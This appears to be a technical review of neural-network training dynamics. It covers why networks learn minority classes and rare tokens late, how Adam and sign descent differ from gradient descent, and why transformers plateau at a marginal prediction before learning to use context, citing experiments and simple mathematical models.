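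Their explanation uses the equations for learning one mode at a time. They treat each image's internal representation as freely adjustable, which amounts to giving a two-layer linear network inputs with nothing in common. They find one mode for each of these distinctions. At 10:1, the modes' strengths are in the ratio 3.2 to 2.3 to 1, so if the strongest takes 40 steps to learn, the others should take about 54 and 126. The model predicts the order correctly but not the timing, perhaps because it assumes squared error and plain gradient descent, which the experiment didn't use.

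In this model, the loss on the rare digits never rises if the starting weights line up with the modes, because the network then learns each mode independently and each one only brings the predictions closer to the correct labels. A bias term or overlap between inputs could make that loss rise at first, but this model has neither.

### Thirty imbalanced datasets

*On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) is the widest survey of the drop. They trained fully connected networks on 30 two-class datasets with imbalances from about 2:1 to 129:1, using Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Recall on the majority class reached at least 99% within three epochs. Recall on the minority class typically fell to 0% before it began to rise, and the loss on that class usually rose before it fell.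 On three balanced datasets, the networks learned both classes at about the same pace.

Some heavily imbalanced datasets showed no such collapse. The table compares four of them with one where the collapse occurred. The silhouette coefficient measures how well separated the classes are. It is near 1 when they form distinct clusters and near 0 when the clusters overlap.

| Dataset | Imbalance | Silhouette coefficient | Minority examples | Early collapse? |
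|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network attacks (kddcup) | 100:1 or 110:1 | 0.91 | 22 | No |
| Proteins (protein_homo) | 111:1 | 0.56 | about 1,300 | No, but slower to learn |
| Mammography | 42:1 | 0.45 | about 260 | No, but slower to learn |
| Forest cover (covertype) | 13:1 | 0.11 | about 2,700 | No, but slower to learn |
| Bacterial proteins (ecoli) | 39:1 | 0.46 | 7 | Yes |

On the network-attack dataset, the neural network learned the two classes equally fast and did well on new examples of both. Mustapha and colleagues conclude that imbalance does no harm when the classes are well separated. They point to the number of minority examples to explain the other three exceptions. The mammography and ecoli datasets have similar imbalance and separation, but ecoli has only seven minority examples. When the imbalance was below about 10:1, the early drop was small on all the datasets.

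Batch size may explain part of this. Each batch held between a hundredth and a thirty-second of the dataset, so a protein batch contained 13 to 40 minority examples on average, while fewer than one in four ecoli batches contained any. By the argument about small batches, the protein network had a much better estimate of the minority gradient. That can't explain the network-attack result, since those batches averaged less than one minority example. Perhaps the network fitted the majority so quickly that the majority gradient shrank before performance on the minority fell much, but the study tracked losses and accuracies, not gradients. A drop shorter than one epoch could also have gone unnoticed.

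By the end of training, the networks fitted the minority training examples almost perfectly, but their recall on new minority examples was generally much lower. Mustapha and colleagues infer that the networks reduced the remaining training loss by memorizing the late-learned examples, without learning features that carry over to new cases.

The results clearly show poor recall on minority classes, but late learning is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A class with seven examples would be hard to generalize from no matter when the network learned it, and the fifth of that dataset held out for testing contains only one or two minority examples. Balancing the training data by repeating minority examples improved recall on new ones, but a large gap remained on the most imbalanced datasets.

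### Stereotypical predictors and their correction

In the experiments so far, the minority is a rare label. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory for any small group in the data, such as the high-income women who make up 3% of a census dataset. The theory is about "bias amplification", because during training the model at first neglects the group even more than its small share of the data would suggest.

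The theory compares two kinds of endpoint, each a setting of the network's weights. At a stereotypical predictor, the gradient of the majority's loss is zero, so training on the majority alone would stop there. At a representative predictor, the gradient of the total loss is zero. A stereotypical predictor can be far more capable than the constant solution. If the majority consists of nine kinds of object, it may distinguish all nine and still fail on the tenth. Rubruck and colleagues link the constant solution to the early neglect of minority classes. A stereotypical predictor is most like the constant solution when every majority example has the same label.

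Bachoc and colleagues prove that, under strong imbalance, each stereotypical predictor has exactly one representative predictor close to it. Outside small regions around the stereotypical predictors, a step that lowers the total loss also lowers the majority's loss. Training gives up some accuracy on the majority to improve the minority only inside these regions.

Their simplest example has a single weight $x$, with majority loss $x^2/2$ and minority loss $0.01(x-1)^2/2$. The stereotypical predictor is at 0 and the representative one is at about 0.0099. Starting from −2 with a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent takes about 525 steps to reach 0 and about 230 more to cover 90% of the remaining distance to the representative predictor. Even at the representative predictor, the minority loss is still 98% of its value at the stereotypical one. A predictor can therefore be representative,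 in the sense that its training loss included the minority, and still predict the minority poorly. A large network has many more weights and can often fit both groups.

In one test, the minority made up 3% of the images. The researchers trained an 18-layer network first on the majority alone and then on all the data. The second phase took 469 epochs, although it moved the weights by only 0.6% of their overall size.

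They also measured how much longer a network needs to reach 90% accuracy on the minority than to reach 90% overall. With the same kind of network on CIFAR-10, the minority took 292% longer when one class was cut to 1% of its normal size. The delay was 164% when the class kept 10% of its images and 113% when it kept 30%, and there was no delay at 80%. Larger networks generally had shorter delays. The figures depend heavily on the accuracy threshold. At 99%, the delay for the smallest class was 61%, partly because overall accuracy also takes longer to get that high. Two datasets with 3% minorities had delays of 45% and 416%, so the minority's share of the data doesn't determine the delay.

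The theory's lower bounds on training time apply to an "unlucky" path that runs straight through a stereotypical predictor, and the theory doesn't prove that every network passes through one. An ordinary random start also delays learning of the minority, but much less than the worst case. In one comparison, a network with an unlucky start took 600 epochs to reach 99% accuracy on the minority, while one with an ordinary random start took 140. A run that stopped once overall accuracy passed 99% took 100 epochs and left the minority with a much higher loss.

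### Thousands of rare classes at once

With two classes at 99:1, a network that neglects the minority can still do well on average. Language is different because its many rare words together make up a large part of any text. Under Zipf's law, a common approximation, the $k$-th most frequent word has a frequency proportional to $1/k$. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) argues that this abundance of rare words is a main reason plain gradient descent does poorly on text.

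In one experiment, researchers trained a small version of the language model GPT-2 and sorted its vocabulary into ten groups by frequency, each covering about 10% of the text. With gradient descent, the model made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while with Adam it improved on all of them.

To check that imbalance was the cause, the researchers created it in image data. They added about 10,000 new classes to MNIST, with five images each, by copying existing digits and putting a small barcode in the corner. Half of the data then belonged to rare classes. Gradient descent made almost no progress on that half, while Adam made progress on both. The gap between the optimizers also appeared when every step used the whole dataset, so the randomness of small batches can't be its only cause.

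A simplified model shows why. Suppose each class $k$ has its own weight $w_k$, which should go to zero, and contributes $\pi_k w_k^2/2$ to the loss, where $\pi_k$ is its frequency. After $t$ steps with learning rate $\epsilon$, gradient descent gives

$$w_k(t) = (1 - \epsilon\pi_k)^t\, w_k(0)$$

If the most common class has a frequency of 0.1, the model learns it in one step with a learning rate of 10. At the same learning rate, a class with a frequency of 0.0001 moves only 0.1% of the remaining distance per step, so it needs about 690 steps to get halfway. A much higher learning rate would speed up the rare class but make the common one unstable.

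Sign descent avoids this problem by using only the sign of each slope, so every weight moves by the same amount per step however rare the class is. Adam behaves similarly because it divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. For a simple classifier in which all examples of a class are identical and different classes share no features, Kunstner and colleagues prove that the loss on class $k$ falls like $1/(\pi_k t)$ under gradient descent, so a class that is ten times rarer takes ten times as long to reach the same loss. Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially at a rate that doesn't depend on class frequency.

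This classifier has no bias term, and the loss on every class falls from the start. When the researchers add a bias term, the loss on rare classes rises at first, as in the minority initial drop. They also find that gradient descent learns all classes quickly, despite heavy imbalance, if the examples have almost nothing in common.

Adam has an advantage on rare words, yet the networks trained with it in the 30-dataset study neglected the minority class at first. A likely reason is that Adam rescales the step for each weight, not for each class. In a model with thousands of possible words, each rare word has its own output weights, and Adam can speed up their learning. With two classes, the gradients for the two sets of output weights are exact opposites, so the majority class largely determines the direction of both.

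### What later work adds

Yadav, Xie and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefit of SignGD*, reduced the problem to a model with no input, which can learn only the constant solution, that is, how often each word occurs. They prove that the number of steps gradient descent needs to reach a given accuracy at a fixed learning rate grows almost in proportion to the vocabulary size. For sign descent, the number grows roughly with the square of the logarithm of the vocabulary size. So with a large vocabulary, gradient descent can match the frequencies of common words early while still being far from the frequencies of rare ones.

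*Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) found that sign descent scales better than gradient descent as the vocabulary grows if word frequencies follow Zipf's law or fall off more slowly, but worse if they fall off faster.

Whether sign descent helps also depends on the batch size. In the experiments by Yadav and colleagues with 10,000 words, sign descent did worse than gradient descent with batches of 64 and 1,024 words, and better with 32,768. A small batch contains few of the rare words. When a word is missing from a batch, the update lowers its probability, and sign descent takes a full step however low that probability already is.

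Batch size matters for full language models too. Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) found in *Is your batch size the problem?* that carefully tuned gradient descent with momentum, which carries over part of each earlier step, can match Adam on the same amount of text if the batches are small. It did better than Adam in a run with a billion-parameter model and batches of 16 sequences. Gradient descent fell furthest behind on rare words when batches were large, but this extra disadvantage disappeared with small batches. The word frequencies were the same in both cases, so imbalance alone doesn't create the gap. Smaller batches give more steps for the same amount of text, and rare words need many steps under gradient descent.

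Adam makes faster progress, but it can leave the probability of a rare token (a word or word fragment) below its true frequency, according to Kar (2026) in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*. The probability gets a large upward push when the token appears, then many small downward pushes while it is absent. Adam's running average is highest just after the token appears, so it shrinks the upward push the most. Lowering the learning rate doesn't fix the underestimate.

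Kar derives the size of the error for RMSProp, which is essentially Adam without momentum. If a token appears at regular intervals, its probability settles at a fraction

$$\rho(\kappa) = \frac{\kappa}{2(e^{\kappa/2} - 1)}$$

of its true frequency, where $\kappa$ is the gap between appearances divided by the number of steps over which the running average fades. The fraction is 77% at $\kappa = 1$, 22% at 5 and 3% at 10. When tokens appeared at random intervals, the error at high $\kappa$ was larger still.

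In a small language model trained with Adam and a short-memory average, rare tokens typically got about 7% of the probability they should have had. A longer memory raised that to about 94%. Kar notes that the batches of millions of tokens used to train large language models would limit the problem to extremely rare tokens, while fine-tuning with small batches could affect much of the vocabulary. Nobody has measured the effect in a large model.

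## How does a network start using context to settle an ambiguous input?

Suppose that in some collection of text the word "lamb" means the meat 80% of the time and the animal 20% of the time, and that the word before it always shows which, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". A network that has to name the meaning can ignore the word before "lamb" and still be right 80% of the time. Rivière and Trott (2025) used these and similar phrases in *Start Making Sense(s)* to study when language models learn to tell meanings apart.

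| Prediction | Loss when "lamb" is meat | Loss when it is the animal | Average loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained guess (50/50) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 50% (ties broken at random) |
| Marginal (80/20 every time) | 0.223 | 1.609 | 0.500 | 80% |
| Conditional (uses the neighbour) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Learning the frequencies reduces the loss by 0.193 nats, and using the neighbour removes the other 0.500. In the experiments below, networks learn the marginal prediction first and often keep making it for a long time, even though using the neighbour would reduce the loss more.

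An experimenter can check whether a network uses the context by randomly shuffling the neighbouring words among the sentences and measuring the loss again. If the network ignores the neighbour, the loss stays at 0.500 nats. If it instead gives a probability of 99% to whichever meaning the neighbour indicates, its loss before shuffling is 0.01 nats. After shuffling, the neighbour indicates the wrong meaning in 32% of sentences (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8), so the loss rises to 1.48 nats and the accuracy falls to 68%, which is worse than ignoring the neighbour. The increase in loss shows how much the network depends on the context.

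### A task with equally likely targets

*Marginals Before Conditionals* (Sahasrabudhe, 2026) reduces the problem to a minimal task in which each input consists of a string and a selector token. Every string has $K$ equally common targets, and the selector determines which one is correct. With 1,000 strings and 10 targets each, the dataset has $D = 10{,}000$ combinations to learn. If a network ignores the selector, the best it can do is give each of the string's targets a probability of $1/K$, for a loss of $\log K$ (2.30 nats for 10 targets and 3.00 for 20). Combining the string with the selector can bring the loss to zero.

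Sahasrabudhe trained a transformer with four layers of four attention heads each. Its loss fell to about $\log K$ within a few hundred steps, stayed there, and later dropped to nearly zero. The height of the plateau didn't depend on how the selector was written. With $K = 10$ targets and selectors of one to four tokens, the loss levelled off between 2.32 and 2.39 nats, close to the predicted 2.30.

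This plateau is the marginal stage: the network already knows which targets go with each string, but not which of them the selector picks.

### How long the plateau lasts

The waiting time is the first step at which the loss falls below a set fraction of $\log K$. In the main series of runs, Sahasrabudhe kept the number of strings at 1,000 and raised $K$ from 3 to 36. Four of the ten results were:

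| Targets per string ($K$) | Dataset size ($D$) | Waiting time in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,000 | 450 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1,850 |
| 20 | 20,000 | 3,950 |
| 36 | 36,000 | 8,750 |

The waiting time grew roughly as $D^{1.19}$, so doubling the dataset made the wait about 2.3 times as long. But $K$ and $D$ rose together in these runs, so either could have been responsible. Sahasrabudhe separated them by holding $D$ at 10,000 and using fewer strings whenever $K$ went up. The wait was about 1,600 steps whether each string had 5, 10, 20 or 36 targets. At a fixed $D$ of 20,000, the wait was longer but again didn't change with $K$.

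It is a little surprising that $K$ doesn't affect when the change happens, because using the selector can reduce the loss by 3.58 nats with 36 targets and by only 1.61 with 5. The timing depends on the number of combinations to learn, but apparently not on how much the loss can fall.

Much of the dependence on $D$ may arise because, at a fixed batch size, one pass through a dataset twice as large takes twice as many steps. If the network needed a fixed number of passes, the exponent would be 1. Between the smallest and largest datasets in the table, the wait grew 19-fold while the data grew 12-fold, so the number of passes rose by only about 60%.

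I would not lean on the exact exponent, one might say, and the data give good grounds for that caution.

The usual 95% interval around 1.19 is 1.14 to 1.31, but most of the data points come from a single run each. When Sahasrabudhe repeated nine settings with three random seeds, the standard deviation of the waiting time was between 22% and 71% of its average. At $D = 36{,}000$, the three seeds averaged 10,867 steps, against 8,750 for the single run in the table. A separate comparison of network designs found an exponent of 1.70 for transformers, but it too increased $K$ and $D$ together. All the transformers were small, so nobody knows how the waiting time changes with model size.

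That comparison did show that the plateau can occur without attention. Recurrent networks, which read their input one token at a time, and gated feed-forward networks, in which some units scale the outputs of others, both plateaued at a loss of $\log K$ before learning to use the selector.

### Do all the strings change together?

A flat average can hide steady progress. If the network solved the strings one after another, each string would have its own sudden change. To check whether this happened, Sahasrabudhe sampled 200 strings and counted how many of each string's targets the network got right at different points in training.

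| Targets per string | Share of the waiting time elapsed | Average accuracy | Strings at least 80% correct | Strings 100% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% | 15.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 97% | 64.5% | 31.5% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 151% | 96.9% | 99% | 75% |
| 20 | 48% | 8.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 96% | 50.8% | 1.5% | 0% |
| 20 | 149% | 87.0% | 87% | 8.5% |

Halfway through the waiting time, the network had solved no strings to the 80% standard. By one and a half times the waiting time, it had solved nearly all of them. Sahasrabudhe concludes that the network learns to solve the strings together, because once it has a working mechanism for reading the selector, it can use that mechanism on every string.

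The 80% standard makes the change look more abrupt than it was. Average accuracy was already above chance at the halfway point, at 15.4% compared with 10% for guessing among the string's targets. If every combination of string and selector had the same independent 64.5% chance of being right, about 25% of strings would reach the 80% standard and 1.2% would be perfect, close to the measured 31.5% and 1.5%. So no string was far ahead of the others, which rules out learning string by string. But the same numbers would appear if the network memorized individual combinations in a random order, all within the same stretch of training, so establishing a shared mechanism requires examining the network's internals.

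Sahasrabudhe found an attention head that routes information from the selector. It formed during the plateau, preceding the fall in loss by about half the waiting time. Sahasrabudhe tested the heads' importance by setting the output of one at a time to zero. Before the loss fell, this raised it by at most about 0.02 nats. Midway through the fall, one head in the first layer had the largest effect. It stood out clearly with 20 targets, where its effect was 1.72 nats, compared with 1.07 for the next head. With 10 targets, its effect was 1.41 nats, and the other three heads in that layer were nearly as important, at 1.27 to 1.30.

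After training, removing any first-layer head in the 10-target network raised the loss by more than 3 nats, whereas ignoring the selector would have added only 2.30. Removal must therefore do more than return the network to its marginal prediction, perhaps by making it confidently wrong. Sahasrabudhe acknowledges that zeroing a head gives later layers inputs unlike those in training, so these figures are a rough guide to what each head does.

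In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) ran a stronger causal test on a different task. They trained transformers with 44 million parameters on invented biographies, with sentences such as "James Frida Zhu holds a degree in Statistics." The wording shows that a field of study comes next, but only the name determines which one. The loss on these answers first fell to the best level possible without knowing anything about individuals, then plateaued. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people, much as Sahasrabudhe's grew with $D$. The results were averaged over five seeds.

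Zucchet and colleagues then trained new networks from scratch, replacing their attention patterns with ones saved during another network's training. When the patterns came from after that network's plateau, the new networks had no plateau. Patterns saved at step 500 or 1,000 worked worse than those of an untrained network, probably because learning the marginal prediction had temporarily shifted attention toward the words that announce the type of answer and away from the name.

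Other experiments are consistent with this account. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) compares checkpoints from the plateau with checkpoints from the end of training, and finds that answers to a given sentence template vary less from person to person during the plateau. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) also finds that attention improves before the loss does, and that intervening on attention changes the plateau's length.

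Sahasrabudhe also tried a version with two selectors, to see whether the network would learn them in turn. The first selector narrowed a string's 20 targets to one of five groups, and the second picked one of the four targets in that group. The loss fell from about 3.0 nats to nearly zero with no plateau in between. A network can therefore go from using no context to using all of it, without a separate stage for each piece of information. With 200 targets per string and a dataset of 200,000 combinations, the network was still at the marginal prediction after 100,000 steps.

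### Why the marginal prediction is a saddle point

An example with two strings, P and Q, and two targets, A and B, shows why the loss stops falling. The target for P is A with selector 1 and B with selector 2, and for Q it is the reverse. All four combinations of string and selector are equally common, so the marginal prediction always gives A a probability of 0.5.

Consider a weight that runs directly from selector 1 to the score for A. Selector 1 appears with P, where A is right, and with Q, where A is wrong. The slope of the average loss for this weight is

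$$\tfrac{1}{4}(0.5 - 1) + \tfrac{1}{4}(0.5 - 0) = 0$$

P's examples raise the weight by exactly as much as Q's lower it. As with XOR, neither part of the input helps alone, and only a unit that responds to a combination, such as "P with selector 1", can lower the loss. When the weights into and out of such a unit are both small, each grows slowly because the other is small, as $a$ and $b$ did in the equations for a single mode. The marginal prediction is therefore a saddle point.

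A linear network cannot reduce its loss below $\log K$. It can only add the selector's contribution to the string's, so a given selector value favours the same outputs whatever the string is. Sahasrabudhe trained a two-layer linear network on the task for 30,000 steps. Its loss stayed at $\log K$, and shuffling the selectors made no difference to it.

The "lamb" example is easier to learn than this case. If "marinated" indicates meat whichever word follows it, a direct weight from "marinated" to "meat" has a slope of 0.8 × (0.8 − 1) = −0.16 at the marginal prediction, so gradient descent can start using the neighbouring word at once. A long plateau is more likely when the same context means different things for different inputs. Language contains both kinds of context, which limits how far Sahasrabudhe's result applies to it.

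Sahasrabudhe tested whether opposing gradients from different strings determine the length of the wait. If they did, more strings should mean a longer wait, but the test found no such increase. However, two opposed strings are enough to cancel the slope completely, and adding more can't make it flatter. The result counts against cancellation as an explanation of the wait's length, but cancellation could still explain why the loss levels off.

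Measurements of curvature confirm that the plateau is a saddle. Curvature is the rate at which the slope of the loss surface changes as the weights move in a given direction. It is positive where the surface curves up and negative where it curves down. During the plateau with 20 targets, the largest curvature was typically 2.8 and the smallest −0.005, so the surface curved up sharply in some directions and down very gently in another. At the end of training, the smallest curvature was slightly positive, as it would be near the bottom of a valley.

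The slight curvature explains why networks are slow to leave the plateau, but it doesn't predict how long they take. Under plain gradient descent with the baseline learning rate of 0.001, a small displacement along a direction with curvature −0.005 would take about 200,000 steps to grow by a factor of 2.7. The actual networks left the plateau within thousands of steps. An optimizer such as Adam, which takes larger steps in flat directions, could explain part of the difference, and so could a loss that gets steeper a little further along the path.

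### Why more noise makes the wait longer

Random batches make every training step noisy, and Sahasrabudhe found that this noise makes a network take longer to start using context. We would expect the opposite, because noise should help a network leave a place where it is stuck. It should help the network cross a ridge that encloses it, or move off a flat point, as shaking the ground would make a ball resting on a mountain pass roll off sooner.

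Raising the learning rate, which makes the random part of each step larger, delayed the change. A sevenfold increase made the wait 3.6 times as long, whether counted in steps or tokens, because every step used the same amount of data. With small, noiseless steps, the same increase should have cut the wait to a seventh, so the actual wait was about 25 times as long as expected in that case.

Comparing batch sizes by the number of training steps overstates the effect of noise, because a smaller batch contains fewer tokens. If the network needed a fixed amount of data, halving the batch would double the number of steps even if noise had no effect. Counted in tokens, the wait was still 1.8 times as long with smaller batches, and only this factor is evidence about noise.

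The average wait over three seeds doesn't rise steadily with the learning rate, although Sahasrabudhe describes the effect as monotonic. At $D = 10{,}000$, the average was 5,950 steps at a learning rate of 0.003, 9,867 at 0.005 and 8,533 at 0.007. The seeds vary too much to distinguish the last two averages. The overall slowdown is clearer at the extremes. At $D = 5{,}000$, all three runs left the plateau within 50,000 steps at learning rates up to 0.01, while at $D = 36{,}000$ at least one run failed to do so at 0.002. None of the 24 runs near this limit that left the plateau returned to it.

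The proposed explanation is that noise pushes the network towards the marginal prediction. Random steps tend to carry weights away from regions where the gradients are large and variable, and towards regions where they are small. *Stochastic Collapse* (2023) gives this idea a theoretical basis by showing that, for certain simple solutions, even a saddle point can be attractive if the noise is strong enough relative to the curvature around that point. Sahasrabudhe's results are consistent with this explanation, but a high learning rate might also keep disrupting the attention head while it forms.

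Sahasrabudhe tried adding noise directly by corrupting the labels at a rate of 0.2, and the wait became 16 times as long. The result is inconclusive because corrupted labels also make the selector a less reliable guide to the target. The longer wait could come from the added noise, from the network having less to learn from, or from both.

### When one answer is more common than the others

In Sahasrabudhe's task, all the targets for a string are equally likely, so the plateau shows averaging rather than a preference for the most frequent one. If one reading were more common, the plateau should be lower, at 0.500 nats for an 80/20 split compared with 0.693 for a 50/50 split. The network should also predict the common reading every time, and so get every case of the rare reading wrong until it uses the context.

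The wait might change too. At the marginal prediction, the average squared error that remains for the context to explain is

$$1 - \sum_j p_j^2$$

where $p_j$ is the frequency of answer $j$. This is 0.5 for two equally common answers, 0.32 for an 80/20 split and 0.02 for 99/1. If the time to learn is inversely proportional to this signal, as it roughly is for the modes of a linear network, an 80/20 split would need about 1.6 times as long as an even one, and a 99/1 split about 25 times as long. Sahasrabudhe's finding that $K$ doesn't matter is no evidence against this, because the same quantity only rises from 0.80 to 0.97 between 5 and 36 equal targets. The estimate is rough, and it needs an experiment with unequal answers.

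Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) ran the closest existing test in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences that end in a special trigger token. Half the time, the next token is a generic one, the same in every sequence. The other half, it is a token that followed the trigger earlier in the same sequence. This token is one of 65 and varies between sequences. Without context, the generic token has a probability of 50% and each of the others less than 1%, for a loss of about 2.78 nats. Finding the right token in the context lowers the loss to 0.69.

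The network learned to predict the generic token within very few steps, and only then began to learn the context-dependent one. Chen and colleagues explain this order by calculating the first gradient step in a simplified model. The feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately, gets a clear signal for the generic token because that token is right in half of all sequences. The attention layer's signal is noisier and smaller by a factor of the vocabulary size. After training, the two kinds of answer were largely in different parts of the network. When the researchers removed the second feed-forward layer, the network gave the context-dependent token a probability of about 98%.

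*One-Layer Transformers are Provably Optimal for In-context Reasoning and Distributional Association Learning* (Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang, 2025) analyses a similar task beyond the first step. It proves that, for one-layer transformers with a restricted set of adjustable weights, training approaches the lowest possible loss, with the feed-forward layer predicting the generic token and attention predicting the token that depends on context. Chen and colleagues also saw a language model favour "the" before it learned to supply the right name, which is early evidence of the same learning order in natural text.

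Unlike in the "lamb" example, the context in this experiment never shows whether the generic token is coming, so even a perfect network keeps giving it a probability of 50%. The experiment shows a network learning the frequent answer first, but not how it learns to stop giving that answer when the context rules it out.

Two other results bear less directly on unequal frequencies. In the biography experiments, Zucchet and colleagues made some people appear more often than others, which is separate from making some answers more common. This shortened the plateau unless the imbalance became extreme. The second result concerns how long a network takes to reach a marginal prediction in the first place. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, measure ambiguity by the effective number of answers, the exponential of the entropy, which is 2 for an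 even split between two answers and 1.65 for an 80/20 split. In their analysis, a network's last layer initially learns a distribution spread evenly over $k$ answers at a rate proportional to $1/k$, because each answer appears less often as $k$ grows. With an uneven split, a network might therefore learn the marginal prediction sooner but take longer to start using context.

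## Why can the stage without context last so long?

A network can stay at the marginal prediction for a long time because the gradient there may contain almost no information about the context. In the example with strings P and Q, the slope for a weight from the selector cancelled to zero. In the general form of that example, the label is the product of two numbers, $y = xz$, where $x$ (the input) and $z$ (the context) are each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability.

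Suppose the network predicts $b + w_1x + w_2z$, all three parameters are zero, and the loss is half the squared error. The slope of the loss for $w_1$ is minus the average of $xy$. Because $x^2 = 1$, $xy$ equals $z$, which averages zero, so the slope is zero. The slopes for $b$ and $w_2$ are zero too. A weight on the product $xz$ would have a slope of −1, but this network has no such weight.

Larger problems give even less guidance. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studied labels that are the product of $k$ out of $n$ inputs. The product of any other set of inputs has no correlation with the label, even if the set differs from the right one by a single input. If the label depends on three of 50 inputs, there are 19,600 possible sets, and a guess with two of the three inputs right predicts the label no better than a guess with none.

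### Two small weights multiplied together

A real network has to build the product out of parts. In the smallest model of this, a weight $a$ controls how strongly the context affects a hidden unit, and a weight $c$ controls how strongly that unit affects the output. The prediction is $ac \cdot xz$, and the two weights follow the equations for a single mode of a linear network, with the strength and the time constant both equal to 1. If both weights start at a small value $\epsilon$, they at first grow as $\epsilon e^t$. This exponential reaches 1 at time $\ln(1/\epsilon)$, which is about 4.6 for a start of 0.01 and 9.2 for a start of 0.0001. In the full equations, growth slows near the end, and the product $ac$ is halfway to its final value at those times. If both weights started at exactly zero, they would never change.

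An output bias has no second weight that slows its learning. If its target is 1, it follows $db/dt = 1 - b$ and learns at full speed from the first step. The direct weight from "marinated" in the "lamb" example also learns at full speed from the first step.

| What the network has to learn | Time until the loss is 10% lower | Time until the loss is 90% lower |
|---|---|---|
| A bias term or direct weight, from 0 | 0.05 | 1.2 |
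| A product of two weights, each from 0.01 | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| A product of two weights, each from 0.0001 | 7.8 | 9.6 |

The drop takes about 1.8 time units from either starting size, so smaller starting weights lengthen only the wait before it. Making the weights a hundred times smaller only doubles that wait. A weak signal lengthens the wait more. If the context affects only one example in a hundred, the weights grow a hundred times more slowly and the wait is a hundred times as long.

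Longer chains of weights are also much slower. With three weights multiplied together, each grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two. Ignoring the slowdown near the end, growing from $\epsilon$ to 1 takes about $1/\epsilon - 1$ time units, which is 99 when $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and 9,999 when it is 0.0001. Barak and colleagues proved a related result for an idealised network that multiplies three or more weighted sums. As the number of inputs grows, nearly all of the training time passes before the error rate falls below 49%, compared with 50% for guessing.

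Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Get Rich*, found both speeds within one simplified transformer. Part of its task was to copy the token two places before the last one. The other part required an induction head, an attention mechanism that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came after it. Attention by position depended directly on a single parameter. Attention by content depended on a query weight times a key weight, the two numbers that determine how well one token matches another. The network removed 99% of the loss on the first part while 99% of the loss on the second remained. The plateau that followed had a length proportional to

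$$L\,\ln(1/\sigma)$$

where $L$ is the length of the sequence and $\sigma$ the size of the starting weights. Some of the dependence on $L$ arises because the second part contributes less to the loss in longer sequences, so the product of weights isn't the only cause of the delay. The proof also covers a very reduced setting, with six trainable numbers, random numbers in place of words, and layers that train one at a time.

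The explanation so far is for plain gradient descent. Adam takes larger steps than plain gradient descent where gradients are small, but with random batches, much of each step may be noise and the useful part can still be tiny. Plateaus are also common with Adam, and one occurs in the next experiment.

### Is attention the slow part?

Gopalani and Hu gave a one-layer transformer a list of 16 numbers and trained it to output the sum of each neighbouring pair, keeping only the remainder after division by 17. The first output was a copy of the first number. For every other output, the network needed both numbers in the pair. Knowing only one leaves 16 results equally likely and lowers the loss by only about 0.06 nats, from 2.83.

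During the plateau, the network got the first output right and did poorly on the rest. Other tasks had similar partial solutions. In multi-digit addition, for instance, the network first learned the leading digit of the sum, which can only be 0 or 1.

The remaining outputs became repetitive. Within about 50 steps, roughly 80% of outputs were the same as the one after them. The network's internal representations of different output positions also became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Neither pattern was present before training.

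We should expect repetition when we reduce a marginal prediction to its most probable answer at each position. The 17 possible sums are almost equally common in this task, so a network that ignores the numbers gives them almost equal probabilities. A tiny difference then decides which sum is most probable, and it can be the same sum at every position. The near-parallel representations are better evidence that the network was treating the positions alike, since they don't depend on picking the top answer.

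To test whether attention was responsible, Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention to the correct positions by 10 from the start of training. The network learned faster, and the similarity peaked at about 0.6. When they multiplied it by 0.2 or 0.5, the plateau lasted longer. They then gave new networks some parts from a trained one and trained the rest from scratch. The plateau disappeared when they reused the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens) and attention weights, but remained when they reused only the feed-forward layer, or only the embeddings and output layer.

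Gopalani and Hu don't explain why attention is slow to learn. The two-weight model suggests a reason, because attention scores are products of query and key weights, and a head lowers the loss only if later layers use its output. Gopalani and Hu's interventions locate the delay in attention but don't test this explanation.

The length of the context also matters. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, trained transformers on rows of coloured cells, where each new cell depended on three neighbouring cells in the row before. The plateau lasted longer for longer rows, and with 512 cells the network made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased attention towards the right three cells, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps at every length. Changing the number of colours or possible rules did not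 affect how long the plateau lasted.

In a second task, each output was 0 or 1 depending on whether a certain set of input bits contained an even or odd number of 1s. With rows of 32 bits, networks almost always failed to learn the task within 10,000 steps unless the set contained a single bit or all of them. If the arithmetic were the obstacle, a set containing every bit should be the hardest to learn. It may be easy because an untrained attention head already spreads its attention roughly evenly, so the network has little to search for. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) also isolates the search, by requiring the network to pick out one relevant token in an otherwise linear prediction task. With this requirement added, training begins with a plateau.

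Baherwani and colleagues then tested Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. They found the first checkpoint at which a model could do a simple task, such as continuing a repeated string, and copied its attention patterns into the previous checkpoint. This produced most of the improvement without further training. The result supports the same account in natural text, but they chose the attention heads that helped most, up to 16, using the same example on which they measured the gain, so the effect may be smaller on other examples. The largest model they tested had 410 million parameters.

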